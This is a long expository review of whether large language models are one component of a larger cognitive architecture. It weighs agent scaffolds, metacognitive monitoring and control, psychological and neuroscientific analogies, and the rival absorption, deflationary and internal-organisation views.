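# Are language models one component of a larger cognitive architecture? The evidence on recursion, self-monitoring and agent scaffolds

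## What the hypothesis says and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. According to the component hypothesis, a language model is one part of a larger cognitive architecture that also includes metacognitive loops. A cognitive architecture is a specification of the fixed parts of a mind, such as its memories, its decision cycle and its ways of learning, and of how those parts interact. Psychologists and computer scientists wrote such specifications long before language models were very useful, and newer ones such as CoALA include a language model as one of the parts. A metacognitive loop is a cycle in which a system assesses its own processing and uses the assessment to change what it does next. Critics of the hypothesis reply that training can put such loops inside the model, or that the loops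 do nothing beyond adding computation.

A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and repair software, illustrates the dispute. Anthropic's documentation for its agent, Claude Code, describes a session that begins with a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. Claude, the language model, outputs a request to run the project's tests. A surrounding program runs them and returns three failures. Claude requests two files, and the program returns their contents. Claude then outputs an edit and another request to run the tests, which all pass. Claude's next output is text with no request, and the program then ends the session. The session took four turns. If the user had set a limit of two, the program would have stopped before the edit.

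OpenAI's Codex works in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the program runs the command the model requests, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. Codex also gives the model a tool for updating a task plan. Each query includes the conversation so far, so the model receives the plan, the error message and the attempted repair as part of its prompt. A user sees one system that plans, runs tests, notices a failure and revises. This raises the question of which part of that system is the language model.

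### From tokens to agents

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) acknowledge that people use "language model" loosely for an agent that converses and acts. In the narrower technical sense, a language model is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In the book's running example, the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". More precisely, the probabilities are for tokens, which are words or parts of words. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words and 27 tokens.

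Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original design), and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. The 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook puts the usual height of the stack at 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer does two things. Its attention step brings information to a token's position from earlier positions, weighted by relevance: in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" draws heavily on both "chicken" and "road". Its feedforward step then transforms each position's vector without looking at the others. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer updates the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ like this:

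$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{Attention}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{Feedforward}(x_i)$$

The plus sign means that each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless a layer removes it, so the stream serves as a kind of short-lived memory.

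A forward pass, or single pass, is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields the probabilities for one next token. The number of layers is fixed, so easy and hard questions get the same number of steps per token, and no layer sends anything back to an earlier one. In the generation loop, a few lines of ordinary code pick a token from the probabilities, add it to the input and run the network again, until a special token marks the end of the response. The chosen token is the only part of the last layer's output that goes back to the first layer. In the running example, the code picks "all", and the next pass gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout.

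A model can use that narrow channel to store partial results. Asked how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8, it can write that the large pizzas make 32 and the small ones 16 before writing 48. The partial results are then in its input when it produces the answer. This written intermediate reasoning is called a chain of thought. Researchers first elicited it by putting worked examples in the prompt. Developers now train for it with reinforcement learning, using programs to check final answers and rewarding responses that get them right. A language model trained this way to write long chains of thought is called a reasoning model. As Raschka points out in *Components of A Coding Agent*, it is still a next-token predictor with a generation loop.

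The scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that supplies tools, memory, prompts and control flow. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that some authors use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the model runs and "harness" for the software that runs it. But it finds that real systems reassemble their prompts and tools while running, so the two phases overlap, and one word can cover both. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. Applying that definition requires first deciding where the model ends.

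### Where the model ends

There are at least three places to draw the line between a model and the larger system around it, and the differences between them are gradual. For example, *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output and an agent as a system that wraps one or more calls to that function, so a single call with no outside action is the smallest possible agent.

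If "language model" means a single forward pass, then a language model is a function from a text to a list of probabilities for the next token. The component hypothesis is then almost trivially true of products, because one pass cannot produce even a sentence. The interesting question that remains is how much the network can work out within a pass, before any output is fed back as input.

If "the model" also includes the generation loop, it includes the chain of thought. When a reasoning model works through a proof and then finds and fixes an error, all of that counts as the model's own work. To remain substantive, the hypothesis must then be that the model still lacks something, perhaps a memory that lasts beyond the session or a monitor separate from the model it monitors. Most of the current disagreement is about this version of the hypothesis.

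Finally, the line can be drawn around the whole agent, including its tools, memory and retries, which leaves the hypothesis with almost no content. Someone who says that Claude fixed the tests is drawing the line here. Raschka complains that discussions of coding ability often treat the model, its reasoning behaviour and the agent product as one thing. This confusion matters here because two people can agree on every fact about a coding agent and still disagree about whether "the model" corrected its own mistake.

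The network itself does not determine which of these boundaries is correct. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) encounters a similar difficulty with the word "I" in a model's output, which could refer to the weights, the running instance or the whole lineage of models. Anyone making a claim about what a language model can do therefore has to say where they draw the model's boundary.

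### Monitoring and control

"Metacognition" is hardly better defined. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds no clear account of what the word means for language models, and notes that many methods are only loosely inspired by psychology. Psychology has a more exact account. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognition into two levels. The object level does the task, such as searching memory for a name. The meta-level keeps a model of the object level that tracks how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level that updates this model. Control is the flow of information from the meta-level that starts, continues or ends the work. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. The object level has no model of the meta-level.

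Their counterexamples clarify the definition. It excludes a mechanism that gets no feedback and a spy who knows everything about a system but cannot change it. It also excludes two department chairmen comparing notes on their departments, because neither is above the other.

A student revising for an exam uses metacognitive control when she sets a level of mastery, studies an item, judges how well she knows it, and moves on once she thinks she has reached that level. Her judgement may be wrong. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they later recalled 49 per cent. Their studying was still under metacognitive control, because they stopped when they judged that they knew the items. The control loop can therefore exist even when the judgement is inaccurate.

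A system can also have only half of the loop. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, distinguishes systems that receive information about their accuracy but do not act on it from systems that apply the same policy to right and wrong answers. A scaffold that reruns every task three times and keeps the last result is in the second group, even if its output looks like reconsideration. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a fuller loop, in which a model's attempts at a problem are the object level, and its self-assessments and a learned rule that acts on them are the meta-level.

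Recent proposals differ on whether the two levels need separate mechanisms. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating agents, requires a meta-level above the agent's main loop, with a monitor that tracks progress and a controller that intervenes. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) use the same memories and decision cycle for both levels, and count reasoning as metacognitive when the information in working memory is about the agent's own processing. They attribute the design with separate modules to Nelson and Narens, but the 1990 definition is based on the direction in which information flows and seems compatible with either design. It would be a mistake to use the definition of metacognition to decide whether a language model needs an outside monitor.

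### Recursion, deliberation and reflection

Much of the argument about loops goes wrong because people use "loop" to mean several things. Recursion means repeating the same computation on its own output. For example, the network runs on "So long and thanks for", the loop adds "all", and the network runs again on the longer text. Deliberation means using intermediate steps to reach an answer, as when a model writes 32 and 16 before adding them to get 48. Reflection means assessing one's own steps and acting on the assessment, as when a model writes that 32 and 16 make 42, then writes that the sum is wrong and adds again.

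Only reflection is a metacognitive loop. The generation loop gives every chatbot recursion, and a chain of thought can contain thousands of tokens of deliberation without any step that assesses another. The wording of the chain is poor evidence either way, because a model may write "let me check that" and then continue exactly as it would have otherwise. The test for reflection is whether a different result from the check would have changed the next step.

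Laird and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-armed robot that puts leftovers into a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for every item. Planning the route from counter to shelf would be deliberation. The robot reasons about its own behaviour when, after its instructor asks for better performance, it recalls a record of what it did, finds that it kept closing a door it was about to open again, and learns to leave the door open while items remain.

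The coding agent is a less clear case. The first test run in the auth.ts session provides ordinary information about somebody's code. The second run tests the agent's own edit, and the agent stops working because of the result, which is control in Nelson and Narens's terms. But the test suite produced the result, the scaffold passed it to the model, and the model's output ended the session. Whether *the model* reflected depends on how much of this process one attributes to the model.

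### Four claims

The component hypothesis bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another.

*Description* is the claim that the best systems in use consist of a model plus loops. Because it is about what engineers build, inspecting the leading systems can settle most of it. The claim gains support if those systems wrap their models in scaffolds and perform worse without them, and loses support if the bare models perform as well. Even if it is true, the loops might only be a convenience that the next model makes unnecessary.

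The claim of *dependence* is stronger. It holds that some tasks cannot be done without a loop, and the relevant boundary is the single pass. A proof that a fixed-depth network cannot compute some function would support the claim, as would a task on which single passes keep failing as models grow while a looped model succeeds. It would count against the claim if single passes caught up as models grew, or matched the loop when given equal computation. A task may need recursion or deliberation (the weak form of dependence) without needing reflection (the strong form), so a result that establishes the weak form does not show that anything has to monitor itself.

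*Separateness* holds that the loop must be machinery outside the trained model. The generation loop is ordinary code, not part of the weights, but counting it as outside would make the claim true of every chatbot. The version worth testing therefore counts the generation loop as part of the model. Evidence for separateness would be models that keep failing to correct themselves, however they are trained, until someone adds an external monitor or controller. Evidence against it would be a model that learns in training to monitor and control its own work so well that an external controller adds nothing. An agent may be helpless without test results from outside the model, but that shows a need for outside *information*, not for an outside controller. A human programmer needs to run tests too, and we still attribute the self-correction to her.

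*Analogy* is the claim that a single pass corresponds to human unconscious processing and the loops correspond to conscious thought. It draws on theories such as global workspace theory, which links conscious access to a limited store that sends its contents to many specialised processes. A match between what people can do without awareness and what a network can do in one pass would support the claim, especially if both also failed at the same tasks. The claim would be weakened if single passes routinely did what people can do only consciously, or if something inside a pass worked like a workspace. Even if analogy is false, dependence could still be true, because whether a task needs a loop depends on the computation it requires and not on how people do it.

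## The case that a language model is one part of a larger mind

People in several fields regard a language model as one part of a larger mind, but they disagree about which part. Engineers who build agents use it to propose what to do next. Some psychologists compare it to intuition, some neuroscientists to the brain's language areas, and at least one philosopher to the voice in a person's head. The harshest critics treat it as a source of guesses for other systems to check. These views rely on different combinations of the four claims, so an objection that refutes one view may not apply to the others.

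### Agents with a decision cycle

The most detailed engineering version is CoALA, a framework that Sumers, Yao and colleagues adapted from production systems, an older kind of AI program, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). A production system is a set of rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. A thermostat, for example, might have a rule to turn on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. The rules only define what could happen, so the system also needs control flow to determine which rule to apply when several fit. Cognitive architectures such as Soar, which dates from the 1980s, supplied control flow, memories and a connection to sensors.

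Sumers and colleagues think a language model is much like a bare set of production rules. A production rule might turn a text $X$ into $X$ followed by $Y$. A language model does this probabilistically, sampling a continuation $Y_i$ from $P(Y_i \mid X)$. So the additions that turned production systems into agents might do the same for language models. This analogy doesn't prove that language models need those additions, and Sumers and colleagues grant that a model's weights already rank the possible continuations, which is a simple form of control flow.

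CoALA gives an agent four memories. Working memory holds what the agent needs in the current cycle, such as the latest input and the goal. Episodic memory holds records of past events, and semantic memory holds facts. Procedural memory holds skills, some of them in the agent's code and some in the model's weights. One of the examples in the paper is a shopping assistant. Suppose a customer asks it for shoes like her last pair, but waterproof. A full decision cycle might run as follows:

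1. The agent's code writes the request into working memory.
2. The code searches episodic memory for the customer's earlier purchases and finds a pair of trail shoes. It then searches semantic memory, in this case the shop's catalogue, and finds two waterproof pairs.
3. The code builds a prompt from working memory and calls the language model, which proposes three actions: show the first pair, show the second, or ask whether she still runs on trails.
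4. The code calls the model again to judge how well each action would meet the request.
5. The code selects the action with the best score. If all the scores are poor, it can reject every proposal and go back to step 3.
6. The agent shows the customer the first pair. Her reply goes into working memory, and the next cycle begins.

When the conversation ends, the agent writes a summary of it to episodic memory, which counts as learning in CoALA. The agent cannot alter the catalogue or its own code, because the designer gave it read-only access to both.

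The language model proposes and judges options, and ordinary code does the rest. Steps 4 and 5 come close to a metacognitive loop, since the agent assesses its own proposals and may discard them. CoALA allows for metacognition but does not require it, and few agents of the time had those steps. Of the five that Sumers and colleagues compare, only Tree of Thoughts, a system for solving puzzles, proposed several options, evaluated them and selected one. Sumers and colleagues leave to future work a mechanism for estimating whether further planning is worthwhile.

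The CoALA framework depends only on the descriptive claim. Sumers and colleagues imagined a future model that simulates the whole cycle in a very long context, and a successor that does so "implicitly in neurons". They thought this was unlikely in the near term, but said that if it happened, CoALA could help researchers find the corresponding circuits inside the network. On that reading, the boxes in the diagram are functions that some part of the system has to perform, and they need not be separate pieces of software.

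A bolder argument appeared in 2023, soon after programs such as AutoGPT had begun to run GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal set by the user. In this argument, a bare language model is like a person with excellent automatic language but no episodic memory and no executive function, the ability to direct one's own thinking. The user of an ordinary chatbot supplies the executive function by setting the goal, judging the answer and trying another prompt if the answer is bad. A program can take over that job. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush, and the program prompts the model to identify what went wrong. If the trouble was the checkout page, a memory search can retrieve earlier orders from similar sites. If the product search found nothing, it can retrieve cases in which a hairbrush was listed under another name. The memory search needs the diagnosis to make its query specific, and the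 agent needs the retrieved cases to act on the diagnosis.

This is a good reason to expect the combination to do better than its parts, but in 2023 it was mostly a forecast. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops and had achieved little of practical use. The argument also relied on the claim that a model depends on the other parts because, on its own, it has one forward pass in which to make a decision and cannot work through alternatives first. This is no longer true of reasoning models, which can write out several options and compare them before answering. The point about memory holds up better, because a longer chain of thought does not give a model any record of last week's session.

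### Intuition and explicit thought

The psychological version of this case starts from dual-process theories, which divide the mind into implicit processes, such as intuition and habit, and explicit ones, such as deliberate reasoning by rules. In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, Sun (2024) places language models on the implicit side. He argues that, like human intuition, they work by association and similarity, pick up statistical patterns from repeated experience, and run without step-by-step executive control. He also cites experiments in which models make humanlike mistakes. One model reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer was also believable. Another was tested on what somebody with a false belief would expect, and answered correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for people.

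Sun's own cognitive architecture, Clarion, has subsystems for action, for reasoning and memory, for motivation, and for metacognition. Each has an implicit level made of neural networks and an explicit level made of symbols and rules. The original networks had three layers and could hold very little of what a person knows. In *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, Sun (2025) replaces them with language models and describes an agent asked for a knife in an unfamiliar house. The explicit level of the action subsystem has no knowledge of the house, so the request goes to the reasoning subsystem, where a language model suggests trying the kitchen. The agent goes there and repeats the process to decide where in the kitchen to look. If the whole attempt is unsatisfactory, the metacognitive subsystem produces a critique of what the agent did right and wrong, which the action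 subsystem uses in the next attempt.

That is a metacognitive loop. But the component that writes the critique is also a language model, and Clarion adds the mechanism that decides when to ask for a critique and where to send it. Metacognition is therefore less separate from the language model than Clarion's diagram, which gives it its own box, might suggest.

Sun wants to make a stronger claim as well as the claim of analogy. He concedes that larger models may someday master symbolic reasoning, and recalls as a warning that Hubert Dreyfus expected computers never to beat the best chess players because they lacked intuition. Even so, Sun would keep explicit reasoning outside the model. One reason is that people want systems they can inspect and control, which a separate symbolic level would make easier. This is a sensible reason to build separate machinery, but it isn't evidence that a mind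 needs it. His other reason is that language models cannot provide metacognitive control, flexible reasoning without extensive retraining, or true learning from a single example. These are factual claims that later models could disprove.

By 2025 he had to account for reasoning models, which do very well at complex mathematics. He answers that people can train their intuition too. A chess master may see a good move before analysing the position, and an experienced logician may reach a valid conclusion without consciously working through the steps. So good reasoning performance doesn't prove that a model uses anything more than intuition. This seems right when a model produces a correct answer in a single pass, but it is much less convincing when the model first writes out thousands of tokens of analysis, since the chess master's intuition is impressive precisely because she hasn't done the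 analysis yet. If written, stepwise reasoning also counts as intuition, it is hard to see what result could count against the theory.

Laird and colleagues disagree with Sun about where metacognition belongs. They start from the Common Model of Cognition, a consensus description of what architectures such as Soar share: a working memory, long-term memories for skills and facts, perception, motor control, and a cycle that selects one action at a time. They use these same parts for metacognition, so a mind built this way needs only information about its own processing, not an extra module.

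To supply that information, they propose three additions. Each module would report on its own state, such as that a memory search failed or that a result feels familiar. An episodic memory would let the agent recall what it was thinking earlier. Working memory would be able to hold imagined situations without the agent confusing them with the real one. They illustrate the first two with the word game Wordle. The agent retrieves "tripe" as a possible answer and gets a signal that the word is uncommon. It searches episodic memory for a past game with that answer and finds none, but gets a signal that the word is very familiar. It infers that an uncommon word that feels familiar was probably the answer to an earlier puzzle, so it discards "tripe" and goes back to guessing.

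Laird and colleagues wrote about minds in general, not language models, but their argument bears directly on the component hypothesis. If they are right, metacognition in people isn't evidence for a separate metacognitive component, because one reasoning process can do both jobs. A language model could in principle be that process, and its context already holds a record of the reasoning it has written down. It is less clear whether the model receives anything like the signal that "tripe" is familiar, and whether it acts on such signals when it does. The Common Model also leaves plenty for other components to do, since a language model with no lasting episodic memory would still lack one of the three additions.

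### Language and thought in the brain

Neuroscience offers more direct evidence, since language appears to be one component among several in the human brain. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews this evidence. A set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, called the language network, becomes active when people understand or produce sentences in speech, writing or sign. It responds to word meanings as well as grammar. Researchers can locate the network in each person by comparing brain activity during language with activity during a similar-looking control task, then scan the same person doing other tasks. During arithmetic, formal logic, reading computer code and thinking about other people's beliefs, the language network is largely inactive and other networks are active.

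Brain scans show which areas are active during a task but not whether the task depends on them. To find out, researchers study people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. People with global aphasia can neither produce nor understand more than a small set of words. Yet Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that some of them can play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. Thought can therefore survive without language. Language can also survive when thought is impaired, as in people with Williams syndrome, who have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language.

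This is disputed even as an account of people. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) points out that separate mechanisms in an adult brain do not imply that language and thought developed separately. Fedorenko and colleagues' best reply is the case of deaf children who grow up for years with little or no access to language. These children suffer harm and some delays in reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics and build causal explanations. The linguist Watumull rejects the whole picture in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts. The aphasia cases are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that view.

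Mahowald and colleagues apply the distinction to machines. Formal linguistic competence is getting the language right, for example knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" takes "are" even though "bedroom" is singular. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and an understanding of other people. They found that models had come close to human level in formal English but were patchy at functional tasks. Developers had responded by fine-tuning models for particular behaviours or connecting them to outside modules. Connecting a module keeps the missing ability separate from the model, whereas fine-tuning puts it inside.

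The argument is weakest where it moves from the brain to the language model. In a person, brain areas outside the language network can do the arithmetic. A language model has no such areas, and it has to predict text that people wrote using everything they knew. Being able to add helps it predict the end of a worked sum. Mahowald and colleagues accept much of this. They say that people can convey so much of their knowledge and reasoning through language that a model can learn non-linguistic abilities from text. They also suggest that specialised mechanisms might need to *emerge* in a humanlike model, which could happen within a single network.

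*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether these mechanisms are distinct inside models, and suggests that new architectures or training methods may be necessary if they are not. Even if an engineer wants separate modules, all of them can be language models. At the symposium *Higher cognition in large language models*, organised by Ichien, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), the psychologist Taylor Webb presented a brain-inspired design in which several instances of a language model each carry out a different specialised process. The brain evidence therefore makes a division of labour plausible, but does not establish where the boundaries between modules should be.

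In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Buckner proposes treating the language model as the inner speech of a system that also has the faculties a model trained only to predict text lacks. He lists these as memories of its own past, a stable point of view, lasting goals, an imagination in which to try things out, emotional reactions grounded in a body, and the executive function needed to keep a long plan coherent. He grants that the list may not fit more recent systems.

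Here Buckner follows the developmental psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who observed that young children talk themselves through difficult tasks and thought that this talk gradually becomes silent. A child learning to tie her shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which keeps the steps in order and her attention on the right part of the lace. Buckner's nearest machine equivalent is Inner Monologue, a Google robot system. Its language model chooses the next step after reading English reports from other modules about the scene and whether each action worked. When the experimenters made one block too heavy to lift and hinted that this was why the action had failed, the model proposed finding a lighter block.

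Human inner speech is useful but not essential. Buckner cites work by Nedergaard and Lupyan in which people who reported little inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but were not significantly worse at switching between tasks. He also cites a finding that people with aphasia are slower and less accurate at tasks that require abstract thought, and at judging their own performance on them. This qualifies the view that thought is fully intact without language, including in metacognition, the area that matters most here.

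Sun and Buckner agree that a language model is a component of a mind, but they compare it to different kinds of thought. Sun likens it to the intuition beneath explicit thought, while Buckner argues that its output resembles explicit thought because it comes one word at a time, is slower than parallel processes, and can be read by other modules. They can both be right if Sun's comparison applies to a single pass through the model and Buckner's to the text that the generation loop builds up. But then a model with its generation loop already contains counterparts to both kinds of thought, so the analogy doesn't show that they belong to separate components.

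### Critics who want an outside check or a different core

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, makes the most demanding version of the argument. In the 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he and his colleagues argued that language models can neither plan reliably nor check their own plans. A plan here is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal, where each action is possible only under certain conditions. For example, a robot cannot pick up a block while another block is on top of it.

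In an LLM-Modulo system, the language model proposes a plan and a set of outside critics examines it. Some critics check correctness. For example, a conventional program can step through the plan and find where an action is impossible. Other critics, which may themselves be language models, assess style or preference. A controller collects the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model proposes another plan. This repeats until a plan passes the critics or the system stops without a solution. The model can also help people write down the domain rules that the critics use.

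This version needs both dependence and separateness, and unlike the others it offers a guarantee. If the critics are sound, every plan they accept is correct, however unreliable the model that suggested it. That would be worth having even if models became very good planners. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the critics describe the world, and nobody knows how to write a sound critic for many tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter. The guarantee also does not show that a model cannot learn to check itself. That was a separate claim about the models of the time, and it has to be tested by experiment.

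Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and argues that the language model should not be at the centre. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a system built around a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's actions would change a situation. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the result, and a cost module scores how bad that result would be. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the cost before the agent acts. A configurator module sets up the others for each task. The world model predicts an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel, because most details of a scene, such as the movement of individual leaves, are impossible to predict and do not matter.

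In talks, LeCun has added an argument against generating answers one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent, then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n .$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model can't recover from an error. If a model can notice a wrong step and go back, a mistake no longer ruins the answer, and a longer chain of thought may even be safer than a short one because it gives the model more chances to fix mistakes. LeCun's argument therefore depends on whether models can correct themselves as they go, which Kambhampati and his opponents also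 dispute.

In LeCun's alternative, the world model and most of the other modules are neural networks that learn from data, with no symbolic reasoner or hand-written verifier above them. It therefore does not support separateness the way Clarion or LLM-Modulo does. LeCun mainly objects to what the central network learns to predict. Someone could accept his whole design and still hold that the loop of proposing, predicting and revising belongs inside the trained system.

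## The rival views and the questions on which they part

Opponents reject the component hypothesis for different reasons. Advocates of absorption expect training to move planning, checking and the use of memory into the model, making the structure around it obsolete. Deflationists think that loops help because they allow more computation and more attempts, and that calling them metacognition adds nothing. Others hold that the trained network already contains something like the wider architecture, which this report calls the internal organisation view.

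### Absorption

The main text for absorption is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that predates today's chatbots. It argues that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off and a method that made better use of computation overtook it. Sutton's warning against "building in how we think we think" applies directly to a design like Clarion, whose parts come from a theory of the human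 mind.

Sutton's lesson applies less clearly to loops. He wants researchers to build in search and learning, the two methods that he says seem to scale without limit. Search in chess is itself a loop in which a program tries moves, evaluates the results and compares them. A plain cycle of proposing, testing and retrying might therefore be compatible with the lesson even if an elaborate layout of memories is not.

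Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, applied the lesson to scaffolds in the June 2025 Latent Space podcast interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He called harnesses a crutch and said that the ideal harness is no harness. His best evidence came from the systems engineers wrote before reasoning models existed, which called GPT-4o many times to get it to reason. Reasoning models then did the same work from the bare question, and in many ways the extra machinery made them worse. Brown expected the newer scaffolds to become unnecessary too. When people began testing models on Pokémon with elaborate harnesses, he wanted to run OpenAI's o3 with none. o3 did not get very far, and he thought the right response was to improve the model.

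Even so, Brown would let a chess-playing model call a tool that reports whether a move is legal. He accepts outside information as long as the model decides when to ask for it. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Johannes Hagemann and Will Brown of the company Prime Intellect make a similar forecast about memory. They expect models to learn to manage their own context by keeping data in a running Python session and calling other models as needed. The data would stay outside the weights, but the model would learn through training what to store and when to look it up.

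Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview on the site Versolexis that a scaffold may improve performance in some area by 10 to 20 per cent, but that the next model then wipes out the gain. According to *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, a set of notes on the interview, his team keeps a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. Cherny also said that no part of Claude Code from six months earlier had survived. This is good evidence that individual scaffolds don't last, but weaker evidence that a model can do without one, because every rewrite of Claude Code still left the model with a scaffold.

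Anthropic's own practice is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that a team of Claude instances with distinct personas reviews the company's code before a human approves it. The title of an AI Corner newsletter piece, *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter*, suggests absorption. But the piece also describes how a model spent 11 days translating Bun, the software on which Claude Code runs, into another programming language, with a large test suite to check its work against. The newsletter concludes that the bottleneck on long tasks is the verification loop around the model.

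Sutton doubts that his lesson favours language models. In the 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he granted that they use a huge amount of computation, but pointed out that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel described a model that abandons one approach to a maths problem and tries another. This did not persuade Sutton, because nothing that happens to such a model changes its future predictions. His objection exposes a gap in the case for absorption, since a model could acquire planning and checking during training and still learn nothing lasting from its work afterwards.

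### Deflation

Games offer the clearest case for the deflationary view that extra computation can explain better performance without appeal to metacognition. In 2015 a program from Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon played 80,000 hands of poker against four professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per 100 hands, according to *RL for LLMs*, Brown's (2026) slides for a Stanford course. Brown told Latent Space that in poker and other games, letting a program think before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. A program that thinks first is simply doing more work on each decision. The slides also describe reasoning models as a way to scale up inference, the computation a model does when it answers. Cherny makes a similar argument about teams of agents, saying that giving a problem more context is a form of extra computation and so increases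 capability.

Some of the gain may need no extra thought at all. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer in ten independent tries. Someone who saw it fail, retry and succeed might think it had learned from its mistake, when it had only tried again with the same chance of success.

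There is also a theoretical argument that a chain of thought can serve as plain working memory for a program that does not assess its own thinking, such as one that sorts a list. An ordinary computer reads from memory, carries out an operation and writes the result back. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) shows how to construct a transformer that does the same in its chain of thought. At each step it writes out the memory addresses that change and their new values, and on later steps its attention finds the latest value at the address it needs. The number of entries per step depends on the program, not on the length of the input.

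But an ordinary computer can also run a program that assesses its own processing, so showing that a loop is serial computation doesn't rule out metacognition. Deflationists must also claim that the same amount of computation would help just as much without the assessments. The formula for repeated attempts has a similar limit. It gives the chance that at least one of the ten attempts is right, but something still has to pick out the right answer. A majority vote can sometimes do that without judging any single attempt, whereas a test suite judges each one.

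### Internal organisation

People also use "deflationary" for a different claim, that a language model cannot think because it is just a next-token predictor. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that one could equally call humans "just next-child producers", since evolution selected us for reproduction. A simple training objective can produce a complicated system, especially when predicting human text well may require modelling the aims of the people who wrote it. They don't argue that language models have cognition. Their rebuttal removes one reason to think the network couldn't contain a cognitive architecture, but doesn't settle whether it does.

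In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* (2026), Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argues that models and people have probably converged on some of the same principles of intelligence. On the podcast Mindscape in August 2026, he described his lab's experiment with Gemma 2B, a small model trained only to predict text. Given "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", the model habitually continues with "red". The experimenters added a rule that swaps red and blue, so that the model had to override this habit. They found separate pathways through the network for the habit and the rule. Making the rule very long weakened its pathway, and performance suffered only where habit and rule disagreed. People show similar effects in the Stroop task, where they have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

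Sripada also finds a production system inside the network. Sumers and colleagues had compared a whole language model to a set of production rules that needs an architecture around it. Sripada treats the residual stream as the working memory, and the layers as a population of rules that read it and add to it. In outline, an attention step does this:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

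Here $v_j$ is a vector of information from position $j$, and the weight $a_{ij}$ grows with the match between a query vector computed at position $i$ and a key vector computed at position $j$. This amounts to a rule of the form "if these match, add that", except that it applies by degrees. The resemblance does not extend to the decision cycle. Soar can go on applying rules until it reaches its goal, whereas each transformer layer applies its rules only once per pass. Sripada concedes that engineers built in the residual stream, so the model did not discover it, and that models need perhaps a thousand to ten thousand times as much text as a child.

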